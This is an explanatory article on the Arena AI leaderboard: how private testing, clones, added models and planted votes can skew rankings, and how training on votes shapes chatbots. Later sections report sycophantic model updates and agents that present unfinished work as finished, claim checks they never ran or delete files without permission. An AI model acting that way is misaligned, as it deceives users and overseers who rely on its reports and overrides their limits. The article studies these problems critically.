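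Part of the imbalance arose because Arena showed some models more often than others. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google was in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. LMArena says it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. This is a sensible way to run a free website, but it also gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

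The last complaint concerns models that Arena stopped showing. Its code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that Arena had cut the chance of appearing almost to zero for 205 of 243 public models without announcing it. This affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 89% of fully open-source ones.

A retired model's score reflects only the prompts people sent while it was active. To show how this can affect a ranking, Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind gradually becoming more common. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Retiring the weaker of these two halfway through changed the order of all four models. Results between real models rarely reverse so completely, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how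 much it distorted Arena's. The difference in retirement rates is also fairly small, and LMArena has to retire old models eventually. Retiring them without telling anyone was harder to defend, and LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

### The rules in 2026

Arena last updated its testing policy on April 30, 2026. The table compares it with the five changes that Singh and colleagues asked for.

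| Request | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena sends the results for unreleased models only to the company, which can withdraw a model during the test |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, with no limit except Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena decides, for example when a newer model in the same series exists |
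| Choose pairs by how uncertain their results are | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has met the last request in full. It has also adopted its own remedy for lucky test scores. In 2025 it planned to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current policy applies to every model that a company tested privately and then released. Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes, but the policy doesn't specify how many.

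Readers can see the problem from the label, but the score still includes the excess. A company can still test 30 variants and keep 29 of the results private. At least 20% of battles must be between public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. Arena shares the conversations from those battles with the company testing the unreleased model to help it improve its models.

The rules are stricter once a model is public. A company can't pause or stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. If a company wants a score before the official release, it has to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the score if the released version is different.

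### Clones on the public leaderboard

Publishing every score would stop companies from hiding bad results, but a company could still enter the same model several times in public and advertise whichever copy did best. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied these clones in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, under conditions that favor Arena. They assumed that voters follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and that each pair of models gets the same number of votes, so any advantage from cloning would come from luck rather than disagreement between voters.

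A clone gives the company another chance at a lucky score. It also takes part in battles with all the other models, which shifts their fitted scores slightly and could help or hurt the company. Hays and colleagues prove that this shift becomes small as the numbers of votes and models grow. An extra copy therefore helps whenever the top scores are close enough for luck to decide the ranking.

In the simplest case, *n* companies have equally good models and one of them enters *k* copies. Its chance of finishing first is:

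*k* / (*k* + *n* − 1)

With ten companies and one copy each, every company has a 10% chance. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

Hays and colleagues estimated the effect on Arena by treating the published scores from January 1, 2026, as the true ones and simulating new votes with up to five clones of each model. On the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, one clone raised some models by about eight places on average. These leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, so luck had more influence. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models near the top or bottom of any leaderboard gained little, partly because a model that already ranks second can rise only one place.

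A ban on clones would be hard to enforce because Arena can't easily recognize them. It can't inspect the inner workings of a proprietary model, and a company could change a copy just enough to make it look new.

Hays and colleagues' solution, You-Rank-We-Rank, doesn't need to detect clones. Each company ranks its own models in advance. Arena then fits the scores as usual and lowers any model that scored above one its company had ranked higher:

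corrected score = the lowest fitted score among the model itself and all the models its company ranked above it

Suppose a company enters two identical copies, X and Y, and ranks X first. If X scores 1452 and Y scores 1471, the rule lowers Y to 1452. If the scores are reversed, nothing changes. Either way, the company's best score is X's, so entering Y doesn't give it a second chance at a lucky score. To benefit from entering both, the company would need to know in advance which copy voters would favor, and it can't know that when the copies are identical.

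In the simulations, this removed nearly all the gain from clones, though a few models could still rise by about two places. It also made the ranking more accurate, because companies often know which of their own models is better. The gain in accuracy persisted when companies made some mistakes in ranking their models, but disappeared once the number of pairs in the wrong order was about equal to the number of models.

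Companies would sometimes have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a company's best model is proprietary and can't come first overall, while its second-best is open-weight and could lead the open-weight leaderboard. If the company ranks the proprietary model first, an unlucky score for that model would lower the open-weight model's score too, so the company would do better to rank the open-weight model first. Hays and colleagues show that correcting each leaderboard separately removes this incentive, but two models could then appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards.

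The more serious weakness is that the proofs assume all models arrive together, while on Arena they arrive throughout the year. A company could enter one clone, see how it does, enter another and rank it above the first, and continue until one scored well by luck. Arena would need a further rule to prevent this, such as a limit on how often a company can put a new model at the top of its list.

Private testing could help by letting a company find out which of its models people prefer before it has to rank them. Hays and colleagues add that this gives no unfair advantage as long as the public score uses only new votes.

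### Added models and chosen prompts

Even without luck, a company can also gain rank from entries that aren't copies of its own model. Bradley-Terry ranks models roughly by Borda count, so a third model can change the order of two others. *Leaderboard Hacking* measured the size of this effect using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. The researchers added ten copies of whichever existing model would help a chosen target most. The largest gain took a target from 19th place to 4th, but most targets rose between one and seven places.

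They also added up to 10,000 votes on prompts that suited the target model, such as those in a language it handled unusually well. This raised some models by as many as 15 places. The added votes were copies of real ones, so each could be an honest judgment of the two answers.

Combining added models with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten. A large jump in rank can also come from a small change in score. The easiest models to move were those just below many others with slightly higher ratings, because a few points were enough to pass them all. Hays and colleagues found the same pattern with clones.

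### Planted votes

Someone could also vote dishonestly to help a particular model. Arena hides the models' names to prevent this, but several groups of researchers have shown that the protection isn't complete.

In an early study, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, including two of Arena's founders, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, considered votes in battles involving the target model. Rui Min and colleagues then showed that votes on other models can also change the target's rank, because it depends on its rivals' scores. *Leaderboard Hacking* builds on both studies. With planted votes alone, limited to about 10% of the total, the best strategy raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

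These figures come from simulations. The researchers added votes to stored data, assumed that the attacker could tell which models were answering, and included no system for removing suspicious votes. They did not test their methods on the live site, for ethical reasons. Companies do use private testing, however, and Singh and colleagues measured its effect on Arena itself.

The number of planted votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. Arena's text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, so 2% would be 184,000 votes, which would be hard to cast without anyone noticing. Some specialized leaderboards have closer to 100,000 votes and are much easier targets.

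An attacker outside Arena can add votes but can't reverse other people's, which can make the leader harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the leader of a vision leaderboard by reversing 25 of its 29,849 votes, and the leader of a web development leaderboard by reversing 12 of 10,501. Adding votes, up to 5% of the total, changed neither leader. Adding a few votes did change the leader on their main set of Arena data, where the top two models were almost level.

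### Defenses

Arena already tries to block automated voting, and it removes votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary. The test Chiang and colleagues proposed for detecting arbitrary voting could also catch someone who keeps voting against the usual result. *Leaderboard Hacking* suggests looking more specifically for voters whose choices nearly always help the same model, since an honest voter's choices should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it.

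Such checks work best when visitors sign in. They would still miss a large group whose members each cast a few dishonest votes, or one person who mixes dishonest votes with honest ones. Arena could also stop people from looking at many battles and voting only in the ones they want to influence.

Checking voters doesn't help when the votes are honest but the prompts are not representative. The researchers propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group a fixed weight, so that flooding the site with one kind of prompt gains nothing. Somebody would have to choose the groups and their weights.

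To limit what companies can gain by adding models, researchers tested a version of Bradley-Terry in which wins by highly ranked models count for more. It reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Elections in two Pacific nations offer some evidence for this approach. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count in some of its elections, and researchers have documented both insincere voting and candidates who stand to help someone else. Nauru uses a version that gives a voter's lower choices much less weight, and the same tactics seem to work far less well there.

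A simpler defense is to limit how many similar models a company can enter at once. This would reduce the gain from clones, added models and private variants without changing the formula. It would also restrict the companies that Arena now earns money from.

### Arena's customers

In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI companies and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, which is recent income scaled up to a full year. Customers pay by usage, so the income could fall quickly if they stopped ordering evaluations.

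Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena therefore sells a service to companies whose models it ranks. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, an interview with Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes some of them as Arena's backers too, and raises the question of whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest.

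I think Arena has a conflict of interest, even if it has never changed a score for a customer. It decides how many variants a company may test, which results stay private, how often each model appears and when to retire it. Its largest customers may prefer to test more variants and keep more results private, and Arena's rules allow more of both than Singh and colleagues asked for. That doesn't show that money influenced the rules. Arena already allowed private testing when it was a university project, and it reasonably argues that early feedback helps companies build better models.

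Arena presents its independence as the reason for its business. In its October funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argues that the world needs a neutral third party to test how AI behaves in real use, and that it has taken on this role. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos tells visitors that their votes help sustain "a free and independent platform" and says Arena evaluates the labs' models openly. This argument has some merit, because an evaluator that people stopped trusting would have little left to sell. But a large customer can leave at once, while a loss of trust might come years after the decisions that caused it.

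Arena's more convincing argument is that it has published its ranking program and a fraction of its votes, so anyone can recalculate scores from the released data. But outsiders can't see how many variants a company tested before a launch, or how the rejected ones scored. Arena could publish both when the chosen model comes out, and disclose whether the company is a paying customer.

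## How the rankings have shaped model behavior

A company can also raise its chatbot's rank by changing how the chatbot behaves, and votes can guide those changes in three ways. The company can build several versions and release the one that voters like best. It can train a model on the prompts and votes it receives from Arena. Or it can train a reward model on votes and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it.

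There is good evidence that training on votes changes how a model answers, but much less evidence that Arena in particular has changed the chatbots people use. Companies seldom explain how they chose a version or what they trained it on, and most also collect feedback from their own users.

### Choosing the version voters like

When a company picks the version of a model with the highest score, it also picks whatever habits go with high scores. Across the ten chatbots in RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between typical answer length and rating without style control. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the same correlation held across ten versions of one model, the winner's answers would therefore be about 1.54 × 0.78, or 1.2, standard deviations longer than average, even if nobody had decided that answers should be longer.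 The real effect is probably smaller, because one company's versions usually differ less than those ten chatbots did.

The best-known case is Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta released the Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, its announcement reported an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version on Arena was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one developers could download. The announcement mentioned this only in small print.

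LMArena responded on April 8 that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and changed its rules. In the battles, the experimental version gave long, chatty, enthusiastic answers full of emojis, while the downloadable version wrote more plainly and briefly. A few days later, the downloadable version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

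Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimized for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumor that Meta had trained the Llama 4 models on test questions. Meta's defense has some merit, because tuning a model for conversation is ordinary and Meta disclosed it in the small print. But a developer choosing a model by its rank would have expected to get the version that was ranked.

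The 30-place difference shows how much tuning for voters can matter, but Meta didn't publish how it had trained the two versions, so it isn't clear which changes won the votes. The case is weaker evidence that Arena changed the models people use, because even after testing 27 private variants before the launch, Meta gave developers a different model from the one voters had liked so much.

Companies can still easily choose the version of a model that Arena's voters prefer. Constantin describes Arena as a leaderboard that every major lab uses, and companies now pay for detailed results. They presumably act on some of these results, but a lab that also looks at coding tests, safety tests and its own users' complaints could easily choose a version that Arena's voters ranked second.

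### Training on Arena's prompts and votes

Singh and colleagues measured how much a company could gain from Arena data. They fine-tuned a small Cohere base model three times, each time on about 166,000 examples, and changed only the share that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covered instructions, math, code and several languages.

They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts written by Arena's visitors. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

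| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Rating gap to Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | About level | 65.9% |

Most of the gain came from the first 30%, about 50,000 examples. Singh and colleagues didn't try to find the best mixture or training settings, so they regard the gain as a lower bound on what a company could achieve.

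The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena's kind of prompt, but weaker evidence that it helps with nothing else. MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model acquires before fine-tuning, so training on conversations from any source might have left the score about the same. A version trained on ordinary chats from another site would have shown whether Arena's chats had any special effect.

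Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them. If the Arena examples included answers from OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, as the judge, may have favored the versions that had learned to imitate them.

A company can benefit from the conversations without training on them. Singh and colleagues point out that it could use them to decide how much of its training data should be about coding or in Russian, or to generate similar examples. Outsiders would find either use very hard to detect.

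In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its votes, together with rewards for meeting written criteria. This moved FLUX.2-dev up to second place on the text-to-image leaderboard and Ideogram 4 past every open-source model on the public list. The votes came from the same leaderboard, so the result shows that training on votes helps a model win more votes. That may satisfy people who want attractive pictures, but an answer about medicine also has to be correct, and votes are a poorer guide to correctness.

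### Bradley-Terry inside reward models

Most training on human preferences uses the Bradley-Terry formula, whether or not the comparisons come from Arena. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score, *r*. For two answers to the same prompt, the formula is:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Training fits the reward model to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, as on the leaderboard.

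A reward model scores individual answers instead of whole models. By November 2026, the average model on Arena's text leaderboard had been in about 43,000 battles, plenty to estimate its score. An answer usually appears in only one. If each answer's score were fitted separately, every winner would be like Zermelo's unbeaten master, with no finite score. A reward model avoids this by using the same network to calculate all the scores from the text. It therefore learns which features of an answer tend to win, and it can score answers that nobody has voted on.

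A reward model can give a new answer a high score simply because it shares features with earlier winners. Those features may include accuracy, but also length, confidence or praise for the user. On a leaderboard, long answers raise a model's rating only if they win votes.

The votes also provide no basis for comparing scores across prompts, because nobody votes between a poem and a tax calculation. A reward model trained on these votes can predict which of two poems people would prefer, but not whether a poem is better than a tax calculation.

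The larger difference is what happens to the scores afterward. A leaderboard publishes them. In training, they become the goal. The usual method raises the chatbot's average reward while penalizing it for moving too far from its original behavior, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best balance between the two, the chatbot's odds of writing answer 1 instead of answer 2 are:

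new odds = old odds × (voters' odds)^(1/β)

Training can turn a mild preference among voters into a strong habit in the chatbot. The length coefficient from the 2024 style-control fit implies that, between two otherwise equal answers, one that is a standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to write the long answer or the short one. After training with β = 1, it would write the long one 56% of the time, matching the voters. With β = 0.5, the figure is 62%. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it is 92%, so the 44% of voters who preferred the short answer would rarely get it.

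Real training rarely reaches this ideal balance, and developers can correct for length when they fit the reward model, as style control does on the leaderboard. But no correction will cover every feature that voters slightly overvalue.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's score as β times the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training began, and puts that score into the Bradley-Terry formula.

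In 2024 LMArena tested how the choice of reward model affects a chatbot's scores from human voters. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes how LMArena collected 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. LMArena had nine reward models select answers, then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each model's selections. Arena's visitors compared the copies, casting 12,190 votes. Only the reward model differed between copies, so differences in their final scores, beyond chance, came from the reward models' selections.

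Of the ways votes can influence model behavior, training a reward model on them has the strongest theoretical basis and is probably the most widely used. It is also the hardest to trace to Arena, because a reward model can learn just as easily from paid raters, a company's own users or another AI.

### What ten agents learned from votes

The second round of RSI Arena shows what a developer does with such feedback. In that round, the agents retrained their chatbots using votes from the first. Huang and colleagues gave each agent three more days and between 213 and 276 of its chatbot's battles, but did not tell it what patterns the votes contained.

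Eight of the ten chatbots gained on the NVIDIA reference model, and the median gain was 28 points with style control. Their median progress on 12 standard tests was only 2% of the distance between the untrained base model and NVIDIA's version. Across the ten chatbots, gains with voters and gains on tests had almost no relation. Four of them show how much the results varied:

| Agent | Change in rating | Median answer length, in tokens | Change on tests |
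|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | 61 to 508 | +4 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | 326 to 322 | +1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | Longer | −18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | 519 to 305 | +11 |

Some agents did pursue longer answers. One concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and changed its instructions and training examples to get longer answers. Another used a reward model to choose among its versions, but by the agent's own measurement, the reward model predicted votes about as well as answer length alone.

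But answer length doesn't fully explain the rankings. The Step chatbot gained 98 points while keeping its answers the same length, and the Astra chatbot kept its place while shortening its answers by about 40%. The agents also used the votes to find real faults, including incomplete answers, repetition and needless refusals.

The effect on accuracy was small. Median scores rose slightly on tests of conversation and following instructions, and fell by 2% to 4% of the same distance on three tests of knowledge and code. Most of the MiniMax chatbot's fall came from leaving out the answer line that the scoring program looks for, which is a formatting error more than a loss of knowledge.

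Safety improved in some cases and worsened in others. On StrongREJECT, which scores how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, the MiniMax chatbot worsened from 2.6 to 24.5, while the DeepSeek chatbot improved from 12.2 to 1.2. On a test of social bias, the MiMo chatbot's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 56.5%, because it more often named a person when the question gave no grounds for choosing one. Honesty under pressure to lie improved for six of the ten chatbots. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety, and the votes did not consistently guide them toward it.

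These results don't isolate the effect of the votes, because every agent also had extra training time and no group had the extra time without the votes. The ratings are also noisy, with margins of error of 40 points or more. If luck alone decided each change, eight or more gains out of ten would happen about 5% of the time. Even that figure is too low, because Huang and colleagues measured every gain against the same NVIDIA model, so one error in its rating would shift all ten results in the same direction.

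In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on the approval of people who had limited time to check answers. The models became more convincing but not more accurate, and people accepted more of their wrong answers. Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues later found that reward models favored features such as flattery, jargon and vagueness more strongly than people did. If this is right, a company that replaces its voters with a reward model may get more flattery than the voters wanted.

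### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. Users soon found that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

In early May, OpenAI said it thought several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. One of them was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

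The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no test that specifically measured flattery, and it relied on the favorable results.

The feedback came from ChatGPT users, not from Arena votes, so the case isn't evidence that Arena made GPT-4o flattering. It does show on a large scale what can happen when a company gives immediate approval too much weight. A thumbs-up rates one answer by itself, while an Arena voter sees two answers and might notice that one points out a flaw. That could make flattery less effective on Arena, though very positive answers beat neutral ones in LMArena's tone study.

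### The case for listening to voters

Satisfying users is a legitimate aim for a chatbot. One that scores well on exams but refuses harmless requests or stops halfway through an answer isn't much use, and the agents in RSI Arena found both faults in their votes. It is also reasonable for people to like friendly explanations.

Arena also has an advantage over fixed tests, because nobody can memorize answers to questions that visitors haven't asked yet. The mix of prompts also changes over time. Singh and colleagues report that the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model prepared only for the earliest prompts would have been prepared for a rather different mix.

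The protection from new questions is only partial. In 197,217 conversations that Singh and colleagues collected between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month cut the total by about 20% on average. New questions also can't stop a model from learning what kind of answer wins, because a habit such as opening every answer with a compliment doesn't depend on memorization.

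Arena's visitors also ask for only some of what people want from AI. Singh and colleagues note that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded many long documents. They also cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company that tunes its models for these visitors may neglect other users, such as a lawyer with a 90-page contract.

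The objection to training on votes is mainly to relying on them alone. Votes are good evidence of whether an answer was clear, complete and pleasant to read, but they need to be combined with a check on whether it was true.

According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched a leaderboard on July 14, 2026, that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by preference. Including accuracy addresses a weakness in preference rankings that more votes can't fix.

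### AutoEvals

Two weeks later, on July 30, Arena launched AutoEvals, which rank a new model with a reward model before enough people have voted on it. The reward model has learned from millions of Arena votes, and Arena describes the process in four steps:

1. Take real prompts from Arena, each with an answer that another model gave.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Score both answers with the reward model and turn the difference into a vote.
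4. Combine these votes with people's votes on the other models and calculate an Arena score in the usual way.

The automatic votes are fractions. If the reward model scores the new answer at 2.0 and the old one at 1.5, the new model gets e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1), or about 62%, of the vote. The whole process takes less than an hour.

Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank the models that came out later. Its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from people's votes. A high correlation is fairly easy to get when some models are hundreds of points apart, but Arena also checked closer pairs. The reward model put the higher-rated model first more than 90% of the time when the gap was over 10 points, and every time when it was over 15. That is impressive because a model that leads by 10 points wins only about 51% of the votes.

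AutoEvals fix the delay and reduce the role of luck in early scores. But they reproduce any flaws in voters' judgment, because the reward model was trained to agree with voters. If voters prefer a confident wrong answer, a model that imitates them perfectly will score it higher too. Style control can still remove some of the effect of length and formatting, since the last step uses Arena's normal ranking method.

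AutoEvals may also make the problem worse by making selection faster. Arena suggests using them to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a full test with people. A company could then compare hundreds of versions in the time it once took to collect votes on a few. Some versions would score well by exploiting mistakes in the reward model. Arena's test provides little evidence about those versions, because the models in it had presumably not been selected by AutoEval score.

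Arena labels the automatic scores and updates them as people vote. This should expose a model that the reward model rates higher than visitors do, but it won't expose one that gets high ratings from both through flattery.

### Agent Arena

Agent Arena, which opened on June 4, 2026, replaces votes with measurements of what happens when people give an AI agent work to do. An agent can run commands, search the web and create files, so a session might produce a website instead of a paragraph. Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks in one week, and writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%.

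Arena assigns the main model in each session at random. For each measurement, or signal, a model's result is then:

effect = average outcome with this model − average outcome across all models

If users approve 80% of tasks with one model and the average across models is 70%, the first model's effect is 10 percentage points. Random assignment keeps one model from getting all the easy tasks or all the users who already like its maker. Agent Arena also gives recent sessions more weight than old ones, a feature of Elo's system that the text leaderboard had dropped.

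The original five signals were:

- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether the user praised the work more than they complained
- whether the agent fixed its mistakes when the user corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist

The last two don't depend on the user's opinion, because a command succeeds or fails regardless of how charming the agent is. The first two still measure approval, but someone who has just tried to open a broken website can judge better than someone who has read two answers about how to build one.

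New measures can also reward the wrong behavior, and two of these did. Arena's original correction signal, called steerability, gave models that made more mistakes more chances to score. Suppose one agent makes ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixes nine, while another makes two and fixes one. The first would score 90% and the second 50%, even though the second did better work. On September 30, Arena began judging every turn it could, so that getting something right the first time counts.

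The signal for failed commands had a similar flaw. It covered only sessions with errors, so an agent that never made one got no credit. Since October 12 it has measured failures per command, with a language model deciding which failures were the agent's fault. A company that trained its agent on the old signals would have been teaching it to recover well from avoidable mistakes.

Arena now combines four signals into its Agent Arena Index: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and reliability with commands. To do this, it has to choose how much each signal counts. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for November 22, which uses the same four signals, Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points. On task completion alone it came second, 8 points behind the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its lead came from the other three signals. A customer who only cares whether the job gets done might reasonably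 use the same data to choose Sonnet 5.5.

### The Alignment Index

An agent can earn praise by claiming to have finished work that it hasn't. Arena noticed this in the early Agent Arena sessions and calls it "bluffing". Agents usually completed every part of a request that had several, but sometimes one left a part undone and presented the result as complete. A user who believed the claim might well press the approve button.

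The Alignment Index, launched on October 8, 2026, measures this kind of conduct using three signals: actions the user didn't authorize, false attribution, and deceptive completion, which means presenting unfinished work as finished. The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena reported that newer generations did better and placed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

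This comes closest to fixing the problem, because it can penalize a model for behavior that its user missed or even liked. An agent that lies about running a test might score better on praise but should score worse on deceptive completion in the same session.

The index still depends on detecting false claims. If it catches clumsy lies more often than careful ones, a company that trains for a high score could end up with an agent that lies more carefully. Arena could test for this by planting sessions where people already know what the agent did and counting how many false claims the index misses.

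It also covers only work by agents, which usually leaves a record of commands and files to check. An ordinary chat about a medical symptom or a failing marriage leaves no such record. For those chats, the headline ranking still depends on which answer the visitor preferred. Arena publishes accuracy and alignment on separate leaderboards, which companies can leave out of their launch announcements.
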